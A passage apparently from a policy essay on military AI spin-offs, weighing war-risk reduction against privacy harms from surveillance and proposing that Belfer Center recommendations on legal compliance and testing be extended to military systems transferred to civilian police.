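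Ruhl's advice probably still holds if only deaths count. A confidence-building measure that reduced the chance of a war killing 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points would save 10,000 lives on average. That is far more than the 50 or so deaths in the forecast, though the actual number of deaths outside war could be much higher. The comparison is harder for a donor who also cares about privacy or political freedom, because a surveillance system can do great damage to both without killing anyone.

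The Belfer Center's recommendations would need more revision. Its study group wants developers to build military AI that complies with international law from the start, but a tracking system that satisfies the laws of war could still break privacy law when put to civilian use in a city. Its designers would need to know about the civilian use before deciding, for instance, how long to store records of people's movements.

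The study group also proposes requiring states that acquire AI from private companies to ask the developers for information and test the systems themselves. A police force that takes over an army's system should have the same duty, which it could meet by asking for the army's test results and then running its own tests on local streets. The group already recommends retesting and reapproving military systems after deployment. Extending that recommendation to systems that change sector would cover many spin-offs, provided that the army reports the transfers.
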